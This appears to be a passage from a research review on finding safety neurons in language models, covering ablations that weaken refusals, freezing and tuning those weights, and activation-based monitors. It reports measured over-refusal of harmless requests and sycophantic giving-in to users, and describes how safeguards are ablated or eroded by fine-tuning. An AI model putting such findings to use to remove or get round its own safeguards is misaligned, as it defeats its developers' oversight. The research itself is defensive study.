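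In Qwen3-4B, ablating the top 50 of about 350,000 neurons changed the form of the answer on 80% of 520 harmful prompts. Only three answers complied, all with disclaimers. Most often, on 57% of the prompts, a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. These warnings survived the ablation of 500 neurons. A third kind of answer, which used facts to argue against the harmful premise, survived every ablation Liu and colleagues tried. They conclude that the 50 neurons control which refusal template the model uses, while its knowledge of harm is spread more widely and comes from pretraining.

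The scoring method may partly explain why the search found neurons for wording. A score that counts only direct effects on the first word favors neurons near the output, and the 50 neurons were all in the last fifth of the network. Neurons in earlier layers that recognize harm and influence the answer through later layers would get low scores. This would fit the transplant results, which point to earlier layers.

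The measured effect also depends on how answers are classified. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues ablated the same number of neurons and reported that 12 of 14 answers switched from refusal to compliance. The much lower figure for the 520 prompts comes from a classification that separates warnings from compliance, so Liu and colleagues probably counted warnings as compliance in the smaller test.

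Choosing a different word to represent refusal also gave a largely different set of neurons, with only 30% overlap. By contrast, two random halves of the prompts gave sets that shared 47 of 50 neurons. The neurons used for refusal also vary by topic. Those for prompts about suicide overlapped with the general set by 66%, and ablating the general set changed seven of the model's 17 answers to such prompts from unclear to a refusal.

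Results for one family of models may not apply to another. Ablating 50 neurons lowered the refusal metric by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues attribute the last result to an extra normalization step after the MLP. Their own method did better than gradient methods on Qwen3-4B but worse on Llama.

The vision-language study shows that wording and decisions can be hard to separate even with a single method. Li and colleagues ablated neurons and divided the drop in refusals, as judged by a language model that read the whole answer, by the drop in standard refusal phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models. At 0.09, the phrases disappeared about eleven times as often as refusals did, so the neurons mainly affected wording. In models with a ratio near or above 1, ablating the neurons also changed the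 decision to refuse.

The words that safety neurons promote indicate little about their role. When Chen and colleagues translated the output weights of the top safety neurons into words, they found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety.

Backup neurons make it even harder to tell what a search has located. After each round, Li and colleagues kept the confirmed neurons ablated and searched again. The first of three rounds found only 38% to 78% of the final set. In one model, the second round found 55 neurons after the first had found 50. The third round still found 3 to 30 neurons in every model, so the published sets are probably incomplete. This redundancy could also help explain the low overlaps between datasets. If several neurons can do the same job, small differences in the data may determine which of them a method selects.

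### Freezing and tuning the located parts

The most direct way to protect safety behavior is to freeze the located weights during later training. Wei and colleagues tried this while training Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary instructions, which by itself weakens refusals. Freezing the two-thirds of weights with the highest safety scores reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 53% to 23% with 10 training examples, but only from 94% to 89% with 100. They suspect that training creates new routes around the frozen weights.

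Qi and colleagues had much better results when they trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores. They trained three aligned models on news classification, medical questions and grade-school mathematics. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of harmful requests the models answered on two benchmarks.

| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 8.8–11.4 | 15.3–17.8 |
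| 10% chosen by a method of Zhao and colleagues | 7.7–9.9 | 13.6–15.6 |
| 10% with the lowest ESI scores | 0.1–1.1 | 1.7–2.0 |

All three choices led to about the same performance on the new tasks, so the protection did not noticeably reduce it. The comparison with random weights shows that the score contributes to the protection, not just the number of frozen weights. But finding weights that can change safely is easier than finding the ones that produce refusals. Yu and colleagues report a similar benefit from freezing a much smaller part of the model. When they froze their safety circuit while training the model for helpfulness, it kept 96.5% of its safety performance.

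Researchers can also train only the located parts to make an unsafe model safer. Qi and colleagues updated the top 1% of weights in the base version of Llama-3-8B for 100 steps. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% of weights lowered it to 32.7%, and LoRA lowered it to 18.4%.

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons with a probe, groups them by how similarly they respond to prompts, and trains one shared update for each group, using harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. This takes about 400,000 trainable parameters on average, fewer than a third as many as the smallest LoRA tested. Across text-only models, the average success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. Reusing the same groups of neurons in models that had lost some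 of their safety through later training lowered the rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. These figures apply only to attackers who can send prompts but cannot retrain the model.

As with editing facts, good results from training certain neurons do not show that those neurons produced the behavior before training. Qi and colleagues' random baseline is better evidence, because equally small updates elsewhere work less well. This distinction may not matter much to a developer who only wants a safer model.

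Chen and colleagues used the safety neurons they had found to monitor the model, which leaves its weights unchanged. A simple classifier used the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of a prompt to predict whether the response would be harmful. Its accuracy averaged 79.4% on benchmarks it had not seen in training, and it could block a response before the model wrote it.

Strengthening refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Transplanting all MLP weights transferred 61 of 100 refusals of harmful requests, but also 33 of 100 mistaken refusals of harmless ones. These mistaken refusals were selected because the aligned model made them and the unaligned model did not. Transplanting the block with layers 8 to 11 transferred only one mistaken refusal, but also far fewer correct ones.

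Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried to stop a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, from giving in to users who disputed its correct answers. Ablating 20 neurons reduced how often it gave in from 36.7% to zero on 30 questions, but also made it less likely to correct false claims in a single exchange. Doubling the activations of ten of these neurons raised its success rate at correcting false claims from 52% to 88% on 200 questions.
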